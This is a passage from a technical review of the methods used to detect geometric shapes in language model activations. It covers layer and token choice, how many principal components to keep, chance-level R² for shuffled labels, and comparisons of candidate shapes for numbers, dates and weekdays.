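They then re-examined a claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. With linear CKA, a popular similarity measure, the correlation between similarity and language ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correction adjusts for network width as well as the layer search, so the search may account for only part of the drop. Measures based on which points are neighbours hardly changed.

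Comparisons are especially unfair when one side has many layers and the other has one. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared how well speech models and simple measurements of the sound that involve no learning reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels. They estimate that letting each speech model use its best layer accounts for 46% of its reported lead.

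They found a clearer case with images, where the method of choosing a layer determined whether a trained network captured the structure better than its own input. With the best layer chosen for each condition, the vision model ResNet-50 scored 0.731 and raw pixels scored 0.693. When the layer was chosen without using the condition being scored, ResNet-50 fell to 0.605, and raw pixels beat all three trained models in the test. Part of that drop may be real, because different image properties could peak at different layers.

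### Acceptable ways to choose a site

An analyst can use theory to choose the layer and token position in advance. A study of how a model stores the day would use the token that names the day, while a study of how it computes the answer would use the position where the computation happens, which patching can locate without reference to any shape. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a fixed choice. It matched the brain's first visual area to the first layer of an image network, as anatomy would suggest, and an untrained network scored 0.053. Picking the best-scoring layer instead nearly doubled the score to 0.102, but that layer was much later in the network and probably did well because it was small.

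Fixing the layer and token position can also hide real structure if the choice is a poor one. A compromise is to choose them with a rule that doesn't use the outcome. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) describes a geometric score that picks a layer without using the evaluation labels. This method beat always using the final layer by 1.2 percentage points, while the best layer in hindsight beat the final layer by 3.0. Some of that 3.0-point gain may be luck, for the reason just described.

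Another option is to choose the layer on one set of data and report the score on another. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) split its sounds this way, and the study of creative thinking split its human subjects. The split has to match the claim. For weekdays, dividing the prompts in half does little to rule out luck, because both halves contain the same seven days in nearly the same places. If the days form a circle at some layer by luck in one half, they will in the other half too. It would be better to choose the layer using months and then test weekdays there, or to choose it in one model and test the corresponding depth in another.

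The last option is to show every layer, so readers can see whether a circle persists across many layers or appears at only one. The plot should cover both token positions and, at the layers where the computation happens, the points before and after the MLP. Feucht and colleagues plotted their probe results across layers for the day's own token and for the last token.

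## How many principal components should be kept, and which ones plotted?

After choosing a layer and a token position, most analysts keep only the top k principal components of the activations before they fit a shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces each activation from 4,096 numbers to k, and the fit can use only the information that remains. The analyst may discard the concept if k is too small, but too large a k gives the fitted map enough freedom to produce a circle from almost any data.

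For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues kept 64 components, while Engels and colleagues kept five "to avoid overfitting". Feucht and colleagues used five for hours as well. Five is sensible for 24 hours, but for seven days it leaves the probe nearly as free to fit the data as it could be.

### How well shuffled labels fit a circle

If an analyst shuffles the seven day names among the seven centroids and then fits a circular probe, the labels no longer match the centroids, so any success comes from the probe's freedom to fit arbitrary labels. Success is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the targets that the fitted map reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a map that does no better than always predicting the average. For m centroids that span k dimensions, the average R² over all shuffles is exactly k/(m − 1).

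To see why, write the cosines of the m targets as a list y. They add up to zero, so y has only m − 1 free directions, which is six for weekdays. Each component also supplies a list of m scores, one per centroid, and these add up to zero once the analyst has subtracted their mean. Regression finds the part of y that lies in the space of the k score lists, and R² is the squared length of that part divided by the squared length of y. Averaged over all shuffles, the matrix yyᵀ equals

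(‖y‖² / (m − 1)) × (I − J/m),

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. This average treats all directions in the (m − 1)-dimensional space alike, so each of them captures 1/(m − 1) of y's squared length, and k perpendicular ones capture k/(m − 1). The same holds for the sines, and therefore for the two coordinates of the circle together.

| Components kept | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 24 hours |
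|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

With five components, weekdays in scrambled order fit a circle with an average R² of 5/6, or 0.83, and months in scrambled order with 5/11, or 0.45. The weekday fit can't fall below 0.5. Five components leave out only one of the six directions, and because the cosines and sines form perpendicular vectors of equal length, losing one direction can remove at most half of their combined variance.

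The same inflation occurs in PERMANOVA, a method that ecologists and microbiome researchers use to compare groups of samples. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (Manage, Accorsi and colleagues, 2026) derives an expected R² of (g − 1)/(N − 1) for g groups and N samples with no real differences. This is the same formula, because g groups take up g − 1 directions. With five groups, it gives 0.21 for 20 samples and 0.04 for 100. The paper's simulations closely matched the predicted distributions. Its derivation assumes normally distributed data, an assumption the shuffling argument doesn't need.

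An analyst can correct for the average R² expected by chance by reporting the adjusted R², which is 1 − (1 − R²)(m − 1)/(m − 1 − k) for m centroids and k components. An R² of 0.95 from five components becomes 0.91 for months but only 0.70 for weekdays. Even 0.70 is weak evidence, because if the seven centroids were pure noise, spread equally in all directions, a five-component probe would still reach a raw R² of 0.95 about 19% of the time, compared with about once in a million tries for the twelve months.

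All this assumes that the components carry only differences between days. That is true by construction when the analyst runs the principal component analysis on the centroids, as *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) does for ordered concepts. Engels and colleagues ran theirs on individual prompts, so some of their five components may track other things, such as the number of days to add. Scatter among prompts that share a day can only worsen the fit, so k/(m − 1) is an upper limit on the average chance fit. If a five-component weekday probe has an R² below 0.5, something other than the day must be taking up part of the five components.

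The shuffle has to keep each day's prompts together. If an analyst shuffles the labels of all 49 prompts separately, the average R² is 5/48, or 0.10, and a worthless 0.83 looks like a discovery. Manage and colleagues describe the same mistake in medical studies that take several samples from each person. Samples from one person resemble each other, so when a label belongs to the person, the analyst has to shuffle people instead of samples.

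### A perfect polygon in any order

When k reaches m − 1, the average R² is 1, so every shuffle must fit perfectly. For weekdays this happens at six components, provided that the seven centroids span six dimensions. Fitting each coordinate of the circle then means solving seven equations, one per day, for seven unknowns, the probe's six weights and its intercept. These equations have exactly one solution, whichever target each day receives.

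For example, four equidistant points form a regular tetrahedron. If light shines along the line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges, the tetrahedron casts a square shadow with those edges as its diagonals. A tetrahedron has three pairs of opposite edges, so it has three such shadows. Ignoring rotations and reflections, four labels can go around a square in only three orders, and each shadow shows a different one.

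The same thing happens with seven points in six dimensions. If a model represents the days of the week as seven equally distant points, their geometry contains no information about calendar order. Yet one two-dimensional projection, with no stretching, shows them as a regular heptagon in calendar order, and 359 others show the other 359 possible circular orders just as perfectly. A probe fitted to calendar order will find the projection that shows it.

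An analyst can detect this with two numbers. The first is the share of the variation between days that lies in the probe's plane, which can be reported alongside the probe's R². In the imaginary model, this share is exactly a third for any such plane, because the plane covers two of six equal directions. The second is the length of a tour through the centroids in the full space, which Gupta and colleagues used to confirm the calendar order. If all the days were equally far apart, all 360 tours would have the same length, so the calendar order would have no advantage. This second check doesn't require choosing k.

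Holding out a whole day is a more demanding test than the in-sample fit, but its result also depends on k. As *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out, holding out one of only seven weekdays leaves six examples for fitting the probe. With five components and an intercept, the probe has six adjustable numbers per coordinate, so it passes exactly through all six remaining days, whatever their order. That fit is therefore no evidence about the shape, and the probe also fits any noise in the six positions, which distorts its prediction for the seventh. With two components, the probe has three adjustable numbers per coordinate and can fail to fit the six days, so a good fit is some evidence about the shape.

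### When the largest component is only length

Keeping few components is also risky, because principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and the directions with the most variance may have nothing to do with the concept. Lee (2026) gives an extreme example in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to classify each of 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The statements were built from 17 philosophical and linguistic cases, such as "This sentence is false".

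At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, and its correlation with the length of the activation vector was 0.99995. After Lee rescaled every vector to length one and repeated the analysis, the first component explained 26.1% of the variance.

The first two components of the original data held 94.3% of the variance, but the first alone held 92.2% and mostly reflected the lengths of the vectors. An analyst who kept enough components to reach 90% would have kept only the first, reducing each statement to little more than the length of its vector. After the rescaling, the same rule would have kept at least four.

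The discarded directions contained information about whether the statements were coherent. A linear classifier trained on the full layer-12 activations distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 on held-out cases (chance is 0.50). Lee used the components only for display and drew no statistical conclusion from them.

There is a good argument for rescaling, because transformers like Gemma and Llama rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP step, which removes most of the differences in length from what those steps receive. But rescaling also turns a straight row of points that misses the origin into an arc, though always less than half a circle. And if an analyst first projects the points into a plane and then rescales them to length one, they all land on a circle, whatever their original arrangement. Rescaling is therefore safer before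 the component analysis than after it, and a curved shape is worth checking in the original vectors. Rescaling can't put the days in calendar order, which is another reason to trust order more than roundness.

Subtracting the mean is less controversial but can matter just as much. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models in the prompt that the days follow a new order, then tested whether the centroids rearranged themselves to match. In Gemma-31B, the average cosine similarity was 0.986 for neighbours in the new order and 0.979 for neighbours in the ordinary calendar. These values are close because all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. After they subtracted the mean, the distances between centroids had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the new order and −0.04 with the calendar. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean automatically, but a comparison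 of raw cosines doesn't.

### Plotting the second and third components

Plotting the second and third components is reasonable if the first only measures length or something else unrelated to the concept. Engels and colleagues gave such a reason for their GPT-2 plots, but they had picked the components that showed the circle best. An analyst can instead establish that the first component is unrelated to the concept without looking for a circle.

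Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and read the activation at the day. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along the first component, and differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance in the plane of the second and third. Someone who wants to see how the model arranges weekdays should therefore plot the second and third components, and would have made the same choice if the days had formed a line or a tangle.

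This way of choosing a plane can't favour calendar order, because the percentages stay the same if Monday and Thursday swap names. An analyst who fixes the rule in advance therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of getting calendar order by luck, while one who looks through planes until a ring appears has a higher chance. Both analysts may publish the same plot, so they should state in the caption how they chose the plane.

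It also helps to show that a result survives outside the plotted plane. David and Fomin computed the rank correlation with the new order in two dimensions, in three and in the full space:

| Model | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

They conclude that the two-dimensional plots are faithful. That is clearly right for Gemma-31B, but the plot for Qwen-27B makes its geometry look slightly better than it is. The low scores for Qwen-9B make it unlikely that the plot missed a good ring that extends into the third component. The scores compare distances and don't require fitting a map, so shuffled labels average zero in any number of dimensions. Scores in the same row are therefore directly comparable, unlike R² values at different k.

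### Rules for choosing k

The most common rule sets a variance threshold, such as 80% or 90%, and keeps the fewest components that reach it. This retains most of the variation in the data but can still discard the concept being studied, which may account for very little of that variation. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent trees, kept ten components per layer, about 90% of the variance in most layers. The correlation between its probe and the tree rose substantially from 10 components to 50, so much of the information about the tree was evidently in the last tenth of the variance. The main experiments still used ten, because that kept a good part of the signal and gave clearer results when that part was removed.

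The threshold is also arbitrary, so the number of components kept is a researcher degree of freedom. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) gives an example with seven variables in which an 80% threshold keeps four components, while another rule, half the number of variables, gives three. *New Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (2017) compares several criteria and concludes that a person has to make the final decision because the criteria can give different answers.

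Another approach, parallel analysis, compares the data with shuffled copies. The analyst arranges the activations in a table with one row per prompt, then shuffles each column separately, which keeps the values in every column but destroys the relations between columns. The analyst then compares singular values, which measure how far the data spread along each component. In the procedure described in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), the analyst keeps the first component if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of the first singular values from the shuffled tables. The second component is tested against the second singular values in the same way, and so on until a component fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives 19 shuffles as the default and requires the real singular value to exceed all 19 shuffled ones. If the columns were unrelated, the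 first component would still pass this test about one time in 20.

Parallel analysis protects against keeping components that are no larger than *Causality and surrogate variable analysis* (2017) predicts for independent columns. But it doesn't test whether a component is related to weekdays. The clock-time component in Gupta and colleagues' data would very probably pass, because it reflects something real. The method also has a known weakness called shadowing, in which one very strong component hides weaker ones. Shuffling spreads the strong component's variance over the whole table, which raises the threshold for all the others. The length component in Lee's data, which holds 92% of the variance, could easily do this, so the order of operations matters here too.

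Cross-validation chooses the k that best predicts data left out of the fitting, which protects against overfitting to individual prompts. But a random split of the weekday prompts leaves all seven days on both sides, so a probe with six components can predict the left-out prompts well even when the days are placed around the circle in a scrambled order. Cross-validation therefore tends to favour a k that is too large to test the shape. Bi-cross-validation, a variant that holds out rows and columns of the table together, does not use the labels, but it estimates how many components the data support, not how many a circle needs.

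Since each rule guards against a different error, an analyst can also report results for several numbers of components. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used 16 components by default and repeated its main probes with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64. For each target, the best accuracy across layers varied by no more than five percentage points. Several targets did better with a number other than 16, so the default was evidently not chosen to get the highest score.

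When a circular probe's R² is reported over a range of k, it should be accompanied by a second curve for shuffled days, because the average R² for seven shuffled weekdays rises by a sixth with every added component. A steady climb from k = 2 to k = 6 would therefore be expected by chance. A high R² at two or three components that barely rises afterwards is informative, because it means that the circle lies in the directions of largest variance and wasn't assembled from small ones.

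## How does the list of candidate shapes affect which shape is found?

After choosing a layer, a token position and a number of components, an analyst still has to decide which shapes to fit. No method can pick a shape that isn't on its list, and a shape can be chosen only because the others on the list fit poorly. Researchers disagree most about numbers, and have variously described language models' representations of them as a helix, a logarithmic line, a set of circles and a straight line.

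### Do the shapes reported for numbers conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues found a logarithmic line, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025). Levy and Geva found a circle for each decimal digit in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). Zhu, Dai and Sui used linear probes and concluded that the encoding is a straight line. In *Geometric Patterns of Meaning* (2026), a nonlinear plotting method called PHATE produced a spiral.

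Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that the disagreement comes from the methods. The studies do differ in almost every choice:

| Study | Numbers | Activation read at | Shapes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 0 to 99 | The number's own token in an addition problem | Helix, circles, polynomial |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | 1 to 20, and 40 numbers around each of 100, 1,000 and so on | The final "=" of a prompt that asks for a copy of the number | Lines with different spacing |
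| Cacioli | 26 values from 1 to 1,000 | The last token of the number | Line, logarithmic line, power law |

The helix, the line and the circles are compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. If they are right, the same helix can look like a line to a researcher who uses a linear probe to recover a, and like a circle to one who uses a circular probe for the last digit, which can recover the cosine and sine with period 10.

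Circular probes don't always succeed. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe identified the last digit with 84% accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit addition, but with 11% accuracy, about chance, in a model trained on three-digit addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their periods after looking at the data. GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had clear components with periods 2, 5 and 10. They were wary of longer periods but added 100, partly because its component was large and partly because our number system is base ten.

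They then tested the helix against alternatives by replacing each activation with its fitted position on a shape and measuring how much this raised the score of the right answer. For addition, at the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, the circles without the straight part by 6.83, the leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. Restoring the whole activation raised it by 8.34. The periodic features clearly matter for addition, but the straight part that turns the circles into a helix adds only about 5%.

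The ranking changed with the task. Principal components beat the helix on three of five other tasks, and the polynomial tied with the helix when the model had to divide by five and round down. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have structure the helix misses.

Researchers disagree about whether the line is evenly or logarithmically spaced, but the two can't be distinguished using a narrow range of numbers. A linear fit accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm between 50 and 100, compared with about 80% between 1 and 100.

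AlQuabeh and colleagues used a very wide range of numbers. They projected the activations onto one dimension, averaged the projections for numbers around each power of ten, and measured how much the gaps between these averages grow from one power to the next. The gaps grow by a factor of 10 if the numbers lie on an evenly spaced line and by a factor of 1 if the line is logarithmic. Averaging over neighbouring numbers also largely cancels any circle with period 10, so this analysis could hardly have found a helix.

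For Llama-2-7B, the growth factor was 0.83 with principal component analysis and 2.62 with partial least squares, which looks for a direction that varies with the numbers themselves. The paper concludes that only principal component analysis reveals the compression, but 2.62 is also far below 10. By the paper's own criterion, five of the six models had compressed spacing under both methods.

Their control with random letter strings is more worrying. In Pythia-2.8B, strings of increasing length had a growth factor of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for numbers, and were almost as well ordered. Some of the apparent number line in that model may therefore reflect text length. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings were hardly ordered, so length can't explain every case.

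Cacioli found that logarithmic spacing fit better than even spacing at all the layers tested, but this is little evidence for or against circles. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the three listed shapes explained less than 20% of the variation, and they always explained more than 68%. A helix with a strong straight part would not have triggered that search. Of the test values above ten, only 15 ends in a digit other than zero, so a circle for the last digit would barely have shown up anyway.

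### A curve the model doesn't need

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied which part of the geometry a model uses. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger one. At layer 13, the numbers form a curve in the first and third principal components, but patching along a single direction was enough to change the model's choice.

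The mechanism they describe doesn't require a curve. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where each number has its own direction. Some neurons then compare the two numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these local comparisons into one answer. The model computes the position of the larger number. When the researchers patched activations from "60 and 10" into a prompt about 3 and 10, the model answered 3, the first number.

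"Linear" here means that one direction is enough. The numbers need not be evenly spaced along it, so the finding is compatible with a logarithmic line. The search considered only flat subspaces, so it can show that a direction is sufficient for this task but not how that direction compares with a curve. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to the task of comparing numbers and say that other tasks, such as addition, may use more of the curved structure.

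### Scoring seven shapes by their distances

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven candidate shapes with one procedure, which they call supervised multidimensional scaling. For most shapes, each example gets a label y between 0 and 1, such as a date's place in the year. Each shape has a formula for how far apart two labels should be. In the table, δ is the absolute difference between the two labels, and M is the largest label.

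| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Logarithmic line | Absolute difference between the logarithms of the labels |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | The same, with the difference in logarithms in place of δ |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) |
| Discrete circle | The smaller of δ and M + 1 − δ |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 for different ones |

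The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the ideal distance d between every pair of examples, using only their labels.
2. Find points in three dimensions whose distances match the ideal ones as closely as possible.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations x to those points. The goal is a small value of the loss Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d²)². Minimizing it directly is expensive, so the authors use a regression with a small penalty on large weights. For the circle, this is essentially a circular probe.
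4. Apply W to held-out activations and compute the stress, S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d)² / Σd². A perfect fit has a stress of zero. The authors report −log S, so a higher score is better.

They repeated this at every layer and at three token positions. The prompts describe three people, each with a date, time or duration, and end with a question about them. These are the best scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in their largest set of runs, omitting one task about how often events recur:

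| Label | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle, 2.27 | Discrete circle, 2.21 |
| Season of the date | Clusters, 6.85 | Semicircle, 6.55 |
| Warm or cold month | Six shapes tied at 6.31 | |
| Duration | Logarithmic line, 2.94 | Logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle, 1.99 | Logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 |
| Time of day | Circle, 1.21 | Discrete circle, 1.14 |
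| Part of the day | Clusters, 6.98 | Circle, 6.94 |

Tiblias and colleagues report that dates form a circle at the end of the prompt when the question is who did something first, but form clusters when the question is who did it in spring. They conclude that models reshape their geometry to suit the task.

The analysts changed the labels along with the question, using 365 dates for the circle and four seasons for the clusters. Clusters could not have scored best for dates, because 365 equally distant points need 364 dimensions and the map has three. Nearly any shape can fit four seasons, because a linear map can place so few centroids almost anywhere, which is why a semicircle scored almost as well as clusters. The seasons are easy to separate when the question is about them, but to show that the model rearranged the dates, the analysts would need to fit the same labels under both questions.

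The warm-or-cold task is the extreme case. Its two points have no order, so six of the seven shapes fit equally well. The paper recommends simpler probes for such labels. It also warns that its duration labels were logarithmically spaced, so the logarithmic line may come from the dataset.

A separate test on cities compared a flat map with a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere fit best in all three models. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier considered only a flat projection, so they could not have found a sphere.

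### Near-ties and noise

Tiblias and colleagues first compared the shapes with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times. For most tasks, the best shape did not differ significantly from those ranked second to fourth. To distinguish them, they then ran 500 bootstrap rounds. Each round drew a new training set from the same activations, with repeats allowed, and tested on the activations left out. With the bootstrap, the best shape differed significantly from the rest for every task except the warm-or-cold one.

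The appendix describes the 500 rounds as "independent" and again applies the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. These tests compare average ranks across independent blocks of data. The random draws are independent, but every round reuses the same activations, at most 500 per task and model. If each round counts as a block, the difference in average rank needed for significance in the Nemenyi test is 1.27 with 50 blocks, 0.40 with 500 and 0.13 with 5,000. An analyst could make almost any consistent difference significant by running more rounds, without collecting new data.

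For dates in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the discrete circle won in cross-validation, but the ordinary circle won in the bootstrap by 1.862 to 1.841, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.005. Those standard errors are small mostly because the bootstrap had many rounds. Based on them, each score varied by about 0.1 from one round to the next, roughly five times the difference between the two shapes' scores.

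The authors also shuffled the labels and refitted the top-ranked shape. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle's score fell from 1.93 to 0.995, so the method doesn't impose a circle on any data. But a shape can rank first by a clear margin while barely fitting the data. For time of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle also ranked first, but shuffling lowered its score by only 0.066. The authors say that they found no well-organized shape for this task at the end of the prompt, although there is a clear circle at the token that gives the time.

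The stress score makes this more likely, because noise scores better on some shapes than on others. Suppose the activations contain no information about the labels, so the map scatters the held-out points at random. If the scatter is normally distributed and has the most favourable size, the expected stress is

S = 1 − (mean p)²(mean d)² / (mean p² × mean d²),

where p is the distance between two scattered points and d is the ideal distance. For evenly spread labels, this gives 1 − (2/π)(2/3), or 0.58, for a line and 1 − (π/4)(8/π²), or 0.36, for a circle. The corresponding scores are 0.55 and 1.01. The published runs with shuffled labels agree well with this, at 0.47 to 0.52 for lines and 0.81 to 1.00 for circles.

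On pure noise, a circle outscores a line by about 0.46. The circle's lead of 0.41 for time of day in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1.25 to 0.84) is therefore not evidence for a circle. Noise matters less for dates, which have much higher scores, but comparing each candidate with its own shuffled score would still be fairer than comparing raw scores.

### Comparing shapes by their evidence

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used a different score and set a stricter standard for the winning shape. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, but read the activation at the final "=". Their 108 concepts include the numbers, their digits, the carries and the partial products. They call each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing a cell.

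For each cell, they first find the directions that separate the concept's values, then model the coordinates z along those directions as

z = Wᵀφ(y) + noise,

where y is the concept's value, φ(y) is a short list of features that defines the shape, and W is a set of weights that can rotate, stretch or flatten it. They don't score a shape by its best-fitting weights. Instead, they average the probability of the data over all possible weights, using a prior that says which weights are plausible. This average is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It penalizes a flexible shape for spreading its predictions over many arrangements that didn't occur.

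Every shape is compared with a cubic polynomial, which can bend but has no periodic part. The shape must lead the polynomial by at least 5 nats, or 10 nats for concepts with six or fewer values. A 5-nat lead means that the data are about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the polynomial.

The candidate shapes differ in flexibility. The last column below gives the average chance fit from the earlier formula, k/(m − 1), for a shape with k features and the m = 10 digits. Here s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

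| Candidate | Features besides a constant | Average share for scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Line | s | 11% |
| Circle | One cosine and one sine | 22% |
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 33% |
| Open helix | Cosine, sine, s | 33% |
| Circle with a drifting radius | Three features | 33% |
| Torus | Two cosines and two sines, with different periods | 44% |
| Ribbon | Cosine, sine, s, s × cosine, s × sine | 56% |

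A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. The evidence was highest for the ribbon in 1,208 of 1,457 cells and for the torus in 230. Kumar and colleagues call a comparison strongly supported if the winner also leads the runner-up by the required margin and passes tests of stability, held-out error and chance. The winner was a ribbon or a torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons.

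These are also the two most flexible shapes on the list. The evidence penalizes flexibility by only roughly half the logarithm of the number of problems for each extra weight, or 4.5 nats with GPT-J's 8,415 addition problems. With a typical nine coordinates, the penalty for the ribbon's two extra features is about 80 nats relative to the helix. Among the main concepts, strongly supported winners led the cubic by a median of 10,866 nats. With so many problems, even a slight but systematic departure from a simple helix can outweigh the penalty. As with the weekday prompts, though, adding problems only makes the estimates of the same few centroids more precise.

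The list also left out the most relevant rival, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has four periods. The open helix on the list has only one. A torus adds a second period, and a ribbon adds two features that bend the helix. If numbers really lie on the four-period helix, either shape could fit better than the open helix by approximating part of the structure it lacks. Kumar and colleagues say their result refines the helix account rather than contradicting it. A direct test would include the four-period helix in the list.

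### Whose shape is it?

A shape can also belong to a different concept from the one being tested. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21. A probe for the final 1 may therefore find a shape that the model uses for the 21. Kumar and colleagues listed such related concepts before running any experiments. They then removed these concepts' directions from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape owned if its lead over the cubic grew, and inherited otherwise.

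Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned, and none of those were for the answer digits or carries. The sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20 is a clear exception. Removing the two digits took away 70% of the variation, but the ribbon's lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats.

The 19% is a low estimate of how many shapes survive the removal, because a shape counts as owned only if its lead grows. A shape whose lead falls from 10,000 nats to 9,000 counts as inherited, and so does one whose lead doesn't change. Shrinking a shape also tends to reduce its lead, because the noise level stays fixed during the refit. The paper acknowledges that the removal may also delete directions that belong to the concept itself. Conversely, if a related concept is missing from the list, an inherited shape can look owned.

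Finally, they erased the directions that each shape occupies and checked whether the model's answer changed. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four criteria: the concept can be decoded, the shape has the strictest grade of support, the concept owns the shape, and the output depends on it. Owned shapes affected the output no more often than inherited ones (41% versus 42%). The 46 cells come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because some combinations passed under more than one kind of preprocessing. The paper therefore reports counts without a significance test.

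### What a winner can show

The winning shape from a fixed list fits better than the other shapes on that list, on one set of inputs and by one score. This comparison is useful when the shapes represent rival theories. Kantamneni and Tegmark's polynomial did so badly on addition that a smooth curve without periodic features is no longer a serious explanation of what the model uses there. A ribbon beating a one-period helix is much less informative, because no theory predicted the difference.

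The best-fitting candidate should also fit well in absolute terms. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealized helix captures 69% of the variance in how Llama-3.1-8B represents the number of characters in a line of text. That is a substantial fit, but it doesn't by itself show that a helix fits better than another curve. An analyst can test the method by generating artificial data from each candidate, with realistic noise, and checking how often the method picks the right one. If it regularly picks a ribbon when the data came from a four-period helix, then finding a ribbon in the real data can't rule out the helix.

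### Curves from smooth data

Many published controls test whether a shape fits better than it would with shuffled labels. This test is easy to pass because neighbouring values of most ordered concepts resemble each other, and this alone is enough to produce curves.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how word co-occurrence can produce a circle of months. They observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these co-occurrences, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are always sines and cosines. The sine and cosine with the longest wavelength usually have the largest variance, and plotting that sine against that cosine gives a circle.

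The circle of months can form without arithmetic or a deep network. It appears in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which learn only from pairs of words that occur together. At moderate embedding sizes, it remains even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed. The proposed explanation is that the use of many other words also varies with the time of year, so the months can get their arrangement from the rest of the vocabulary.

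Concepts that don't wrap around, such as years or magnitudes, also produce curves. The first component traces roughly half a wave across the range, and the second a full wave. In the simplest case, with positions x running from −1 to 1, the components are proportional to sin(πx/2) and cos(πx). Because cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the second is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. It could explain why a semicircle ranked first for historical events in Tiblias and colleagues' comparison, and why a curve appears in Qwen even though one direction is enough to compare numbers.

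Smoothness also explains calendar order. Seven weekdays have only a 1 in 360 chance of falling into order around a circle by luck, so a random arrangement is unlikely, but the order could still arise because nearby days are more alike. A circle of months is therefore real structure, but it shows little about how a model calculates with months. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has such a circle but adds months in base ten.

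A better rival hypothesis would be that similarity depends only on distance. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in time. With twelve months, that pattern would put at most 63% of the variation between months in the plane of the circle, with the rest in shorter waves. The share would be 18% if all months were equally different and 100% if they formed a perfectly flat circle. A share well above 63% would therefore need further explanation.

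The same reasoning applies to the results for numbers. Any smooth cycle of ten last digits would produce waves with periods 10 and 5 as its two longest, so a torus with those periods needn't mean that the model tracks two separate quantities. Period 2 is harder to explain this way, because if similarity declines exponentially with distance, it should be the weakest wave, behind periods 3.3 and 2.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead report clear components at periods 2, 5 and 10 and none at 3.3 or 2.5, which suggests that GPT-J represents whether a number is even as a separate feature.

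## Which inputs belong in the analysis?

An analyst can get a different shape by giving the model different text, even with the layer, token position, components and candidate shapes fixed. Six common choices can each create, sharpen or hide a shape: which values of the concept to include, how to word the prompts, whether to write them or collect them from natural text, whether to keep only single-token words, whether to remove outliers, and whether to keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.

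### Values, wording and natural text

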